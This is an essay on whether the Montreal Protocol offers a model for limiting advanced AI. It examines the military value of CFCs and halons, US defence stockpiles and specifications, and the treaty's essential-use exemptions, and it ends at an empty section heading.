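# Military and strategic value: why limits on AI may be harder to agree than limits on ozone-depleting chemicals

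## The ozone treaty and the argument that AI is different

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit, and later to phase out, industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Every country now belongs to the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) cite it as evidence that governments with conflicting interests can restrain a profitable technology in time. Critics of the comparison answer that the ozone chemicals gave no country power over another, while governments treat AI as a source of military and economic strength. They think an agreement to limit AI would be more like a disarmament treaty than an environmental one, and would face the same difficulties as disarmament.

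### How CFCs and halons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it lies more than six miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancers and cataracts and harm crops and marine life. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are synthetic gases that came into use around 1930 as safer refrigerants. Manufacturers later put them into air conditioners, spray cans and plastic foam, and used them to clean electronic circuits. Halons are related gases that contain bromine and put out fires.

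What made these chemicals safe to handle also made them dangerous to ozone. Most gases break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out of it with the rain. CFCs do neither. They drift up over years into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine, which then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so a single atom may destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Bromine from halons takes part in similar cycles and destroys more ozone per atom than chlorine does.

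Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in 1974 that CFCs were carrying chlorine to the stratosphere. Eleven years later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40 percent below its 1960s level. The science was still far from settled when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the former chief American negotiator, recalled in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, and that most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly. The assessment that established beyond dispute that CFCs and halons were to blame came out in March 1988, six months after the protocol was signed.

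### What the parties accepted

The Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework treaty, committed its members to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not require any cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts. It covered eight chemicals. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by a fifth, and reduce them to half the 1986 level by the late 1990s. They agreed only to freeze three halons, starting in 1992. The limits applied to both production and consumption, which the parties defined as production plus imports minus exports. Developing countries were given ten extra years to comply.

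As the evidence grew stronger, the parties turned these initial cuts into a complete phase-out. Industrialised countries stopped producing halons for new uses by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, apart from exempted uses, and developing countries followed by 2010. The list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than ninety. Membership became universal, helped by a fund that pays for conversion in poorer countries and had received $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Compliance has been high but not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of the banned gas CFC-11, which a British environmental group traced to illegal production in China. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about mid-century.

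People who talk about copying the treaty usually mean its adjustable phase-downs, trade restrictions, expert panels, fund and exemptions, which together make up the "ozone model".

### Four terms

"Advanced AI" here means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors, such as a system that can write software, analyse many documents and carry out a long series of tasks on a computer. It does not include a program that can only play chess, even if it plays very well.

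Arms control means agreed limits between potential enemies on the development, number or use of military capabilities. In December 1987, less than three months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to admit each other's inspectors. President Reagan backed both treaties, and the missile treaty needed far more intrusive checks.

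The argument about AI depends on the difference between military usefulness and strategic value, which are easy to confuse. Something is militarily useful if it helps armed forces do their work, whether or not their rivals have it too. A halon extinguisher in a tank, for example, can stop a fuel fire from killing the crew, and it works just as well if the enemy's tanks carry the same device. Something has strategic value if having more of it than a rival, or a better version, shifts the balance of power between them. An aircraft that radar can barely detect has strategic value because it makes a rival's air defences less effective.

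A rough test of something's strategic value is how much an army's position worsens when its opponent acquires more of it. Better boots for the opponent make very little difference, but if the opponent learns to read the army's coded messages, the army's position may collapse. Most cases fall in between, since anything that keeps soldiers alive or machines running gives some advantage over an enemy who lacks it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes AI's strategic value as "continuous, not binary". A somewhat better system may bring a somewhat greater advantage, with no obvious threshold like the first working bomb.

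### The argument in six steps

The claims that make up the case against the ozone model lie scattered over several writers. Put together, they run as follows.

1. CFCs and halons gave no state a military edge over its rivals.
2. The strongest state wanted the ozone treaty.
3. Governments believe that advanced AI decides national power.
4. Where a good decides relative power, states weigh what their rivals gain from an agreement, and they fear that rivals will cheat.
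5. Limits on advanced AI are therefore a form of arms control, and arms control rarely succeeds.
6. So the ozone model does not carry over to advanced AI.

The opening claim is about strategic value, not military usefulness. Armed forces bought CFCs and halons. Benedick lists defence among the industries that relied on them, and Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) count military organisations among the bodies that developed substitutes. These facts are consistent with the claim, which requires that no government expected to gain an advantage over another by keeping the chemicals, or to fall behind by giving them up at the same time as everyone else.

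The claim about the strongest state (2) concerns leadership. A leading state, or hegemon, is the most powerful state on an issue and can move others by example, payment or pressure. In the 1980s the United States accounted for about a third of world production and consumption of CFCs. It pressed the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union to accept strong controls, and kept to that position despite late opposition within the Reagan administration. Those who think AI is different see no similar US push for limits today. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that limiting the country's ability to lead in AI would damage its long-term interests. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) finds that both the United States and China put national advantage before cooperation.

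The third step of the argument is easier to defend because it is about what governments believe. It is hard to predict whether AI will decide which states are powerful, but a treaty can fail simply because governments believe it will, since they negotiate on their expectations. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) describes a growing habit of speaking of an "AI Cold War", in which one country's progress automatically counts as the other's loss. It adds that states and international organisations generally regard AI as vital to security.

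The fourth step comes from theory about how states bargain. A state may refuse an agreement that benefits it if a rival would benefit more, which scholars call a concern with relative gains. Suppose an agreement would leave one state better off by three units and its rival by five. If the units measure skin cancers avoided or harvests saved, the first state has good reason to sign, because its rival's larger benefit does it no harm. If they measure something that could decide a future war between the two, the first state would lose two units relative to its rival, and it may refuse.

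A country that broke an AI agreement by secretly training a more powerful system might gain a lead over those that kept their word, whereas a country that secretly makes CFCs harms the ozone layer for everyone, itself included, over decades. Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, asks whether Washington would accept a freeze that it could not confirm Beijing was honouring, or whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, holds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman therefore favours designing enforceable brakes, and thinks a pact could work without trust.

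Ali Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, puts the same worry in terms of game theory. A state that presses on takes the lead if its rivals hold back and avoids falling behind if they don't, so pressing on is the better choice either way. Yet all of them would be safer if all held back. The model applies only if the danger from a race outweighs the prize for winning it, and Dasdan concedes that governments may not see it that way. A government that expects to win and thinks the risks are manageable would have no reason to want an agreement.

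Step 5 contains two claims. The first is that if rivals regard a capability as a source of military power, a limit on it is a limit on each other's arms, whatever the treaty is called. States cannot easily avoid this by limiting only the military part, because AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They think a complete ban on military AI is unlikely for that reason, though they see room to regulate or prohibit particular uses.

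The other claim is historical, and its word "rarely" is stronger than anything in Lamberth and Scharre, who say only that success in arms control has varied. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* supports the stronger wording. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The qualification about substitutes matters because chemical companies and their customers found replacements for CFCs, sooner and more cheaply than forecasters had expected. Dasdan goes further and ranks AI as harder to limit than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on eight counts. On strategic value, Dasdan rates chemical and biological weapons as limited, nuclear weapons as high but purely military, and AI as "extreme" in both military and economic terms. These ratings are one author's judgement in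 a working paper.

Conclusion (6) could mean that nothing in the ozone model is useful for AI. A more modest reading is that the success of 1987 gives little reason to expect a similar success now. This leaves open whether an expert panel or a fund might still help within an agreement that governments had reached for other reasons. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, come close to the modest reading. They think AI governance could borrow from the Montreal Protocol, but warn that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actor and has "more immediate competitive implications".

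The argument also depends on some of the six claims more than others. If historians showed that the US government had been lukewarm about the ozone treaty, the contrast in leadership would weaken, but the worry about relative gains and cheating would remain. If governments did not see AI as decisive for national power, the argument would lose its reason for treating limits on AI as arms control, and a critic of the ozone model would need to find another difference.

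Many people still look to the Montreal Protocol for guidance. The Stimson Center presents its mix of incentives and penalties as a lesson for cyberspace, another field in which states compete. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode with the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, applies the lesson directly to AI, although its published description wrongly states that 198 countries signed the protocol in 1987. In the episode, the Center attributes the ozone hole to an "arms race dynamic" between companies and countries. The race it describes was commercial, and the two camps disagree about whether commercial rivalry over a chemical is similar enough to military rivalry over AI for the lesson to apply.

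## What CFCs and halons were worth to armed forces

In the 1980s armed forces used ozone-depleting substances to put out fires, cool equipment, clean electronics and make missiles. Many of these uses were the same as in civilian factories and offices. But some could determine whether a crew survived a hit, and the claim that the chemicals gave no state a military advantage has to be true of those uses too.

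### Fire protection in tanks, ships and aircraft

Halons became fire-fighting agents through military research. According to Sheinson's *Addressing the Need for Halon Replacement*, the US Army, after its losses in the Second World War, began working with Purdue University in about 1948 to find efficient, less toxic extinguishing agents. The researchers considered about 60 compounds and chose four halons, including the three that the Montreal Protocol later froze (halons 1301, 1211 and 2402).

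Sheinson, who worked on replacing halons at the US Naval Research Laboratory, explains that they were so effective because they act on flames mainly through chemistry. Only about a fifth of halon 1301's effect is physical. Fragments of the molecule, especially bromine, interrupt the reactions that keep the flame going. Each bromine atom can do this repeatedly, through chemistry closely related to the way it destroys ozone. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) telephoned in the 1980s to ask how hard halons would be to replace, Sheinson therefore said they would be much harder to replace than CFCs.

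A shell that pierces a tank can set off a fuel explosion inside it and burn the crew before anyone reaches an extinguisher. *Fire Extinguishing Agents for Protection of Occupied Spaces in Military Ground Vehicles* (Hodges and McCormick, 2010) describes the automatic system that the US Army had installed in its M1 Abrams tank by 1982. Sensors detect the fire and release halon 1301, which puts it out in a fraction of a second. The gas works at a concentration of about 5 percent in the air, a level at which researchers have observed no harm to people. Battle damage assessments after the 1991 Gulf War reported that the systems had been effective.

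Fire is a particular danger at sea. In the Falklands War of 1982, 34 percent of British naval casualties had burns, according to *Enteral Resuscitation*, a medical paper on treating burns in wartime. The National Academies' *Navy-Specific Issues* lists 228 US Navy ships that carried halon 1301 in the mid-1990s. Together they held 1.4 million pounds of it in more than 2,200 fire-suppression systems. Naval aircraft carried about a twentieth as much, mainly to protect their engine bays. The F-14 fighter had another system for an area above the wing that was prone to hydraulic-fluid fires.

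### Cooling, cleaning and missile-making

The fullest account of the other uses is *Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. It describes CFC refrigerants in aircraft, missiles, ships and submarines, where they cooled electronics, weapon systems, people and food. The solvent CFC-113 cleaned circuit boards and metal parts. The Air Force used large quantities of it, together with methyl chloroform, another ozone-depleting solvent, to make the guidance systems of two intercontinental missiles, the Peacekeeper and the Small ICBM. Methyl chloroform was also used to make solid rocket motors.

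Andersen, Morehouse and colleagues (2023) make the broadest claim in *Military Leadership Spun Off to Civilian Sectors Protects Global Security*, where they hold that in 1987 every weapon in the world, along with its support system, depended on ozone-depleting substances for its manufacture, use or servicing. They took part in the phase-out and know the subject first-hand. But they also want armed forces to do for the climate what those forces did for ozone, and that achievement looks more impressive if the dependence in 1987 was greater. Their claim counts a weapon as dependent even if the only link was a workshop that once cleaned one of its parts with an ozone-depleting solvent, when another solvent would have worked as well.

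According to GAO, the Department of Defense bought 12.1 million pounds of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and more than 16 million in 1990. The two totals are hard to compare because the department collected no figures for methyl chloroform in 1989. It classed a use as "mission critical" if the use directly affected combat capability or kept combat equipment working. By that standard, a little over a third of the 1989 purchases were for critical uses.

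The three services applied the standard very differently. The Army counted only one use as critical, suppressing explosions in the crew and turret areas of combat vehicles, and this took 1 percent of the halon it bought. The Navy classed 91 percent of its halon as critical, and its list of critical CFC uses included refrigerating food on ships. An Army official told GAO that a looser definition would have made it harder to push units in the field towards alternatives. The percentages therefore reflect how hard each service was trying to change as well as how much it needed the chemicals, and the Navy's share probably overstates its need.

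Even so, civilian industry was not going to find substitutes for some military uses. GAO names several with no civilian equivalent, including the cooling of shipboard weapons electronics and halon systems in warships, combat vehicles and military aircraft engines. Chemical companies put their research money into the largest markets, so the Pentagon had to pay for work on its own special cases. It estimated that testing and approving new materials for critical uses would cost roughly $250 million. The Navy thought it might need as long as 20 years to stop using some of the chemicals. *Impact to USAF from National and International Restrictions on Use of Ozone-Depleting* (McCarson and Tapscott, 1995), a study for the US Air Force, reports that many Air Force uses were critical to combat, that many others resembled those in the private sector, and that work on replacing halons was moving more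 slowly than work on CFCs.

### How military specifications kept industry on CFC-113

Part of the military's dependence on ozone-depleting chemicals was written into its contracts. A military specification is a technical document that becomes part of a contract and sets out which materials and processes the supplier must use. A supplier who departed from it risked having the goods rejected as defective. GAO reported that over 9,600 specifications and standards called for ozone-depleting chemicals, about 900 directly and 8,700 indirectly. By September 1991 the Pentagon had revised one of them.

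These rules reached well beyond the US armed forces. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA Seeks Changes in Military's Rules for CFCs* (1989) reports that the US military began requiring CFC-113 for cleaning electronic circuits before anyone knew it harmed the ozone layer, and that NATO forces then adopted it. William Parker, the Pentagon's senior environmental official, explained in 1988 that the American rules had become a world standard for making electronics because the military was a large customer and its standards spread through its alliances. Many companies built their whole product line to military rules so that any item could qualify for a military order, and buyers of civilian electronics took the rules as a mark of quality.

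A manufacturer with military customers therefore could not simply switch to a better cleaner when one became available. *Operation Ozone Shield* (Siegel, 1992), written for an American environmental campaign, contrasts such firms with commercial ones. Under pressure from local campaigners, IBM's complex in San Jose cut its releases of CFC-113 from nearly 1.5 million pounds in 1987 to 230,000 in 1989, partly by cleaning disk-drive parts with a water-based system. Military contractors moved more slowly and said the regulations gave them less freedom to change.

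Siegel also estimated that the armed forces and weapons plants accounted for about 37 percent of reported US emissions of CFC-113. Among the 100 industrial plants that reported the largest releases in 1989, excluding the Du Pont plants that made the solvent, military and nuclear weapons plants released almost 32 percent of the total. Siegel reached the 37 percent estimate by applying this share to all reported releases and adding the 5.8 million pounds that the Pentagon used itself.

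That method is rough because it assumes that everything the Pentagon used escaped into the air and that the largest plants were typical of the rest. It also counts all the emissions of any plant classed as military, including Eastman Kodak's works in Rochester. But the Pentagon's own figure was higher. It estimated that the armed forces and their suppliers accounted for nearly half of the country's CFC-113 use in 1986. Both figures suggest that the military was more than a minor customer.

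The remedy was to specify how clean a circuit board had to be and let manufacturers choose the solvent. In March 1988 the Pentagon, the EPA and industry set up a group to test alternatives against CFC-113. But in January 1989, the month the Montreal Protocol came into force, the Pentagon issued a new soldering standard that still required CFCs. The next month Stephen Andersen, then an economist at the EPA, who later co-wrote the 2023 paper, told The Christian Science Monitor that a new specification should be ready in a couple of months. The Pentagon did not replace its standard with a more flexible one until February 1991. By then the group had found eight solvents that cleaned at least as well as CFC-113, so the particular chemical had mattered much less to the military than having clean circuit boards.

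### Why giving them up together cost no one an advantage

None of this refutes the first step of the argument, which concerns only strategic value. That step fits the evidence, because no state fell behind a rival when both gave up the chemicals together.

Soviet tanks had the same kind of fire protection as American ones. The Soviet Armour Blog's *T-72 Firefighting Systems*, a specialist site that draws on tank manuals, describes automatic halon systems in the T-72 and T-64A from 1973 and in the T-80 from 1976. These used halon 2402, while American tanks used halon 1301. Sheinson also names 2402 as the main Soviet halon. The protocol covered both gases, so its limits applied to the fire extinguishers in both countries' tanks.

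When both sides lose the same thing, the balance between them stays roughly the same. Some forces, however, depended on the chemicals more than others. A country that relied on its navy had more systems to convert than one that relied on infantry. A rich country could also store more halon for later, which the treaty allowed because it restricted production but not use. No one appears to have measured whether these differences shifted the balance, but they were surely small compared with the differences between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in tanks, aircraft and warheads.

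Substitutes met the remaining need, though how well they worked depended on the equipment. The US Navy chose the gas HFC-227ea and a fine water mist for new ships, and the National Academies judged each at least as good as halon 1301 at putting out fires. The Army developed a blend of HFC-227ea and dry powder for its newer vehicles, which Hodges and McCormick call "essentially as effective" as halon.

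Halon was harder to replace in aircraft, where weight matters more. The three services selected HFC-125 as the replacement, but it took three times the weight of HFC-125 to do the same job. The Navy used it in the engine bays of the V-22, a tilt-rotor transport. For the F/A-18E/F fighter, the Navy developed a different device, which burns a solid propellant to make inert gas. In live-fire tests, this device needed no more space or weight than a halon system.

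Nobody found an equally good solution for older equipment. Hodges and McCormick ran 157 live-fire tests in 2008 and 2009 and found no drop-in replacement for the halon in tanks already in service, which still draw on the Army's reserve. TEAP, the Montreal Protocol's technical panel, expects in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the world's supply of halon 1301 will run out in 2035, give or take four years.

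Andersen, Morehouse and colleagues conclude that the phase-out maintained or improved the performance of military systems and often lowered their cost. Test results support this for most new equipment, but they do not show that governments could have known it in 1987. Negotiators then had good reason to expect replacements for CFCs in many uses, but much less reason to expect them for halons, for which the evidence came later. Sheinson links the difficulty of replacing halons to the treaty's milder first terms for them.

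### If one side alone had possessed halons

If only one army had had halon in its tanks, it would have had some advantage, because it would have kept more of its trained crews, and probably more of its tanks, than an enemy without it. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, many Israeli tank crews were killed or injured when their vehicles burned. An Israeli manufacturer developed a halon 1301 system in response and began series production in 1981. According to *Explosion suppression system*, an entry in the trade directory Army Guide, the system can detect an explosion within three thousandths of a second and suppress it within a tenth of a second. It is designed to limit burns to the first degree and prevent lung damage from the pressure.

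It is difficult to say how large the advantage would be. *Enteral Resuscitation* gives burns as 10.5 percent of casualties in the 1973 war and 8.6 percent in the 1982 Lebanon war. Even if halon explained the whole fall, the reduction would be about 19 burn cases per thousand casualties. The paper does not attribute the change to halon, and the two wars differed in many other ways. Production of the Israeli system had begun only the year before the Lebanon war, so many tanks may not have had it yet. These figures are inconclusive, but they show no sign of an effect large enough to decide a war.

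The Soviet Union came close to having sole possession of halon protection for tank crews. Its tanks had automatic halon systems from 1973, and the US Army had nothing comparable until the Abrams, about nine years later. This is an imperfect test, because the Soviet heat sensors could be slow to register a fire and the systems used halon 2402, which is more toxic to the crew than halon 1301. Still, if sole possession could shift the balance between two armies, it should have done so in those years, and it is hard to find anyone who thought it had.

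Neither side could have kept such a lead for long. The results of the original American research became public, and the Israeli manufacturer sold its system to customers including Austria, Canada, Greece, Spain and Taiwan. Having more halon than an opponent also brought little advantage. A T-72 carried three bottles, each with little more than a kilogram of the gas. Once every tank had its bottles, a further thousand tonnes would not have made the tanks any more dangerous to the enemy.

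A government in 1987 had more reason to worry about the opposite case, in which it gave up the chemicals while a rival secretly kept making them. The risk was greatest where no substitute existed yet. A missile factory that lost its only approved solvent, for example, might have had to stop work. But the treaty let armies keep using what they had and gave them years to test replacements. A rival that cheated would have saved the cost of new equipment, but its opponents would not have been forced to remove the same protection from their own tanks.

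## How the ozone treaty made room for military needs

The Montreal Protocol has no general exemption for armed forces. Militaries could keep using CFCs and halons mainly because the treaty limits production and imports but does not restrict the use of existing stocks. A government whose forces needed newly made chemicals after the phase-out had to ask the other parties for an exemption, and the request had to pass the same test as one for asthma inhalers.

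### What the treaty counts

Each party agreed to limit its annual production and consumption. Production is the amount the country's factories make, minus any amount the country destroys by approved methods or uses up in making other chemicals. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so, as GAO pointed out in 1991, it does not show how much of a chemical anyone uses. In *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995), a rule on the last stage of the American phase-out, EPA conceded that the word "consumption" may be misleading.

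Suppose a navy buys 100 tonnes of new halon from a domestic factory in 1993, stores it, and loses ten tonnes a year to firefighting and leaks over the next decade. Under the treaty, the country's consumption is 100 tonnes in 1993 and zero after that, although all the gas reaches the air after 1993. If the navy moves halon from a scrapped frigate's extinguishers to a new ship, it adds nothing to the country's consumption.

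In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties also decided not to count trade in recycled and used chemicals as consumption, according to a summary by the Global Atmosphere Division, a government office. They asked countries that imported recycled halon to keep it for essential uses, according to the meeting report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

With this way of counting, governments did not have to police every refrigerator and fire extinguisher. The EPA issued allowances to the companies that made or imported the chemicals. Everyone else could keep using whatever those companies had supplied before production ended.

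### Which uses the Pentagon called critical

On 13 February 1989, six weeks after the protocol came into force, the Department of Defense sent its services a directive, *Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and Halons* (1989). It required them to stop releasing the chemicals unnecessarily, look for substitutes and revise their specifications. They also had to buy and store enough for every mission-critical use that had no substitute yet, including what they would need in an emergency or a mobilisation. The services therefore had to reduce their dependence on the chemicals while stockpiling them, and much depended on which uses they called critical.

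The Pentagon's timetable required non-essential uses of CFCs to end by January 1994, uses that indirectly supported combat equipment by January 1996, and mission-critical uses by January 2000, with an exception for recycled material. The Pentagon also planned to base the size of its reserves on the critical uses that each service declared. A service that classified more of its uses as critical could therefore expect more time and larger reserves.

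The Army defined critical uses narrowly, giving up that benefit, and classed none of its 1989 CFC purchases as critical. The Navy classed all refrigeration, cleaning and fire-fighting on its ships and aircraft as critical, which covered nearly half of its CFCs. The Air Force classed just under a quarter of its CFCs and about three-quarters of its halon as critical.

Some of the difference came from the equipment. A warship's chilled-water plant cools its electronics as well as its crew, and the crew can't leave the ship when a machinery room catches fire. But the services also treated similar equipment differently. The Army put its portable halon 1211 extinguishers one class below critical, while the Navy classed those on its carriers and flight lines as critical. In 1991 the Navy was still replacing carbon dioxide extinguishers with portable halon ones on more than 200 ships. An official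 in the Defense Secretary's office told GAO that nobody had challenged the services' interpretations.

The Pentagon later restricted the critical class to uses associated with weapon systems. GAO reported in its follow-up that this had significantly reduced the number of uses that could continue. The department rejected another GAO recommendation, to set up a system for tracking each use. Its officials argued that the system was unnecessary because, once production ended, too little of the chemicals would be left for most uses to continue.

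### The reserve and the contract ban

The US Congress required the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply organisation, to create and maintain the military reserve in the defence authorisation act for the 1993 fiscal year, passed in 1992, according to *The Ozone Hole and the Montreal Protocol*, an Army history on DENIX, the Pentagon's environmental website. The reserve opened in Richmond, Virginia, on 1 January 1994, as halon production ended in industrialised countries. Each service owns the chemicals in its own account, and an Army office approves every request from an Army unit.

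Because the Army could not buy new halon, it could keep the Abrams tank in service longer only by getting halon from others or using less of its own. The Abrams has taken up to 70 percent of the halon the Army issues in a year. In 1997 the tank's managers announced that they would keep using halon in its engine compartment, so the Army office negotiated for another 211,000 pounds that civilian federal agencies had turned in. A year later the managers extended the tank's service life from 2020 to 2030, which left the Army's stock 400,000 pounds short. They then agreed to replace the halon in the engine compartments.

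In 2002, however, Army auditors recommended that the Army hand back 300,000 pounds of halon as surplus. The Army refused, and the auditors withdrew the recommendation the following year. According to a Department of Defense report for fiscal year 2008, the reserve had become more important because substitutes had proved harder to find than planners expected. The refusal and the later explanation are both consistent with an organisation that preferred to hold too much. A reserve also makes it easier to put off replacing old equipment, and in 1991 GAO had urged the Pentagon to keep its reserves as small as possible.

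The same act also barred new defence contracts, from 1 June 1993, from including a specification that required one of the most damaging chemicals unless a senior procurement official approved it. Engineers had previously needed to get a specification changed if they wanted to avoid CFC-113, but now they needed a signature to keep using it. The Pentagon meanwhile listed the specifications that called for the chemicals, identified substitutes, and cancelled or revised the documents in order of priority. Defense Secretary William Perry's wider effort to abolish almost all military specifications largely overtook this work.

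### Exemptions for new production

Stocks could not cover everything, and for the remainder the parties adopted an essential-use test in 1992. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, a use counts as essential only if it meets two conditions:

- it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society; and
- no available alternative is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

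Even for an essential use, the parties allow new production only if two further conditions hold:

- the user has taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions; and
- existing stocks of banked or recycled chemical cannot supply enough of it at the necessary quality.

The test does not mention armed forces, and no government can decide for itself whether a use passes. Under the 1992 procedure, a government had to nominate a use at least six months before the parties' meeting if it involved halons, and at least nine months before if it involved other chemicals. The treaty's technical panel then examined how much of the chemical the user needed, for how long, and whether it was available elsewhere, before the parties decided whether to allow the use.

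The US Clean Air Act, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 7671c*, lets the President exempt halons and one CFC from the national ban to protect national security, but only as far as the Montreal Protocol permits. Each exemption lasts at most a year and requires a finding that no adequate substitute exists.

For halons, the condition about existing stocks was decisive. The parties agreed in UNEP's *Decision V/14* (1993) that industrialised countries needed no new halon for essential uses in 1994, because most applications had alternatives and banked and recycled halon was enough for the rest. They made no exception for tanks or warships. Three years later, in UNEP's *Decision VIII/9*, the parties authorised some halon 2402, the gas that Soviet tanks had carried, and renewed the authorisation in each of the next three years. The decisions give its purpose only as fire protection, so the users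 may have been civilian, military or both.

A country that missed a deadline without applying for an exemption could expect a rebuke. The Czech Republic missed the 1994 halon deadline because its chemical industry had cooling equipment it considered indispensable. In UNEP's *Decision VIII/24*, the parties recorded this as non-compliance and noted that the country should have applied for an exemption.

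Rocket makers applied for newly produced methyl chloroform and got it. They used the solvent to clean and bond parts of solid rocket motors, where a poor bond can be catastrophic. UNEP's *Decision VI/9* (1994) allowed it for the Space Shuttle in 1996 and 1997. In 1995, UNEP's *Decision VII/28* extended the exemption to 2001 and added the Titan, which the US Air Force used to launch satellites. The parties required the technical panel to review the quantities every year and the need every two years, and users had to destroy any surplus or let the parties reassign it.

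The EPA gave the Titan program a second way to get new solvent. A user that the US government had nominated for an exemption could earn production credits by destroying or chemically transforming old stock, whether or not the parties to the treaty later approved the nomination. For every 100 tonnes it eliminated, the user could make or import 85 tonnes of new chemical. The EPA argued that the treaty allowed this because its definition of production subtracts what a country destroys. The EPA had first proposed opening the credits to anyone, but it narrowed the proposal after several industry and environmental groups objected that the credits would encourage production after the phase-out.

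The most clearly military exemption was also one of the smallest. Poland asked for 1.7 tonnes of the solvent CFC-113 to maintain torpedoes in 1997 and 1998. The secretariat approved the request under an emergency procedure for amounts of up to 20 tonnes, and the parties endorsed the approval in UNEP's *Decision X/6* (1998). They authorised CFC-113 for torpedo maintenance again in 1999 and, in UNEP's *Decision XIII/8*, in 2001. UNEP's *Essential uses* lists later exemptions for CFC-113 in Russia's aerospace industry from 2007 onwards.

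These quantities were tiny compared with the medical ones. For 2003, EPA (2002) allocated 13.2 tonnes of methyl chloroform to the Shuttle and Titan programmes together, and 3,270 tonnes of CFCs to inhalers.

### Halon in military service today

More than thirty years after production ended, many armed forces still depend on halon. In UNEP's *Report of the Fire Suppression Technical Options Committee* (2022), the treaty's fire-protection experts expect military systems to need it until at least 2050. No armed force had told the committee that it had too little halon to meet most of its expected needs. At least one had a surplus of halon 1301 and had offered it to other countries. The committee knew of shortages only in countries whose laws restrict halon imports.

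The US Army has moved its forecast of when it will stop needing halon from 2020 to 2050, as it keeps extending the lives of its tanks and helicopters. According to the Department of Defense's *Briefing on Fluorinated Fire Suppression Products* (2025), halon 1301 remains in aircraft, ships and the crew compartments of older fighting vehicles, and American supplies come entirely from recycling. The Pentagon used the briefing to argue against broad restrictions on fluorinated chemicals, so it had a reason to stress how hard they are to replace. The Army's record supports that claim for helicopters. One joint research programme ended without success in the late 1990s, and a decade later a substitute failed flight tests in the Black Hawk.

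Cost explains more of the delay in tanks. The US Army has a working substitute in its newer vehicles but considers refitting every Abrams and Bradley too expensive. Sweden and Germany began testing alternatives in the mid-1990s and chose another gas, HFC-236fa, which at least eleven other European armies now use when they build or refit vehicles. Sweden aimed to remove halon 1301 from all its armoured vehicles by the end of 2022. These cases show that "no alternative" can mean that the available alternatives are considered too expensive. They don't show that the US Army could have switched at a tolerable price, because its fleet is much larger.

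European law goes further than the treaty by restricting use as well as production. It sets a cut-off date, after which new equipment may not rely on halon, and an end date, by which owners must remove halon from existing equipment. For military vehicles and ships, the cut-off dates fell in 2010 and 2011. The end dates for fixed systems run from 2030 for many spaces on surface ships to 2040 for tank crews and submarines, although the committee reported in 2022 that these were under review. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) applied the same scheme while Britain was in the EU. MOD's *Ozone Depleting Substances* (2016) describes a ban on all use, including military use, with a few exceptions such as critical halon systems, for which the ministry kept its own halon bank.

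Halon has become so scarce that the US government now protects the remaining stock. The EPA, which worked to end halon production in the 1990s, worries that the country will run out and have to buy from China. Some companies destroy old halon to sell carbon credits, since it is also a powerful greenhouse gas. In July 2025 the EPA stopped 30,000 pounds of reclaimable American halon 1301 from being destroyed in France. International Fire and Safety Journal's *The carbon credit scheme that nearly erased Halon-1301 fire suppression agent stocks* reports that in September the agency demanded information about such projects from three organisations. The Pentagon's briefing lists one of them, Wesco, as a source of recycled halon.

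Civil aviation may run short of halon before armed forces do, because it has no reserves comparable to theirs. The 2022 committee estimated that the world's available halon 1301 would run out between 2030 and 2049, and the technical panel later estimated 2035. Aviation representatives have told the committee that the next generation of airliners may still use halon, which would require an essential-use exemption lasting at least 50 years.

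The same arrangement is now starting again with the substitutes for halons. Many armed forces switched to HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and in 2016 the parties agreed to phase those down. Military demand is too small for manufacturers to keep making HFCs, so the committee recommends that armed forces build up stocks.

### Why the other parties could accept this

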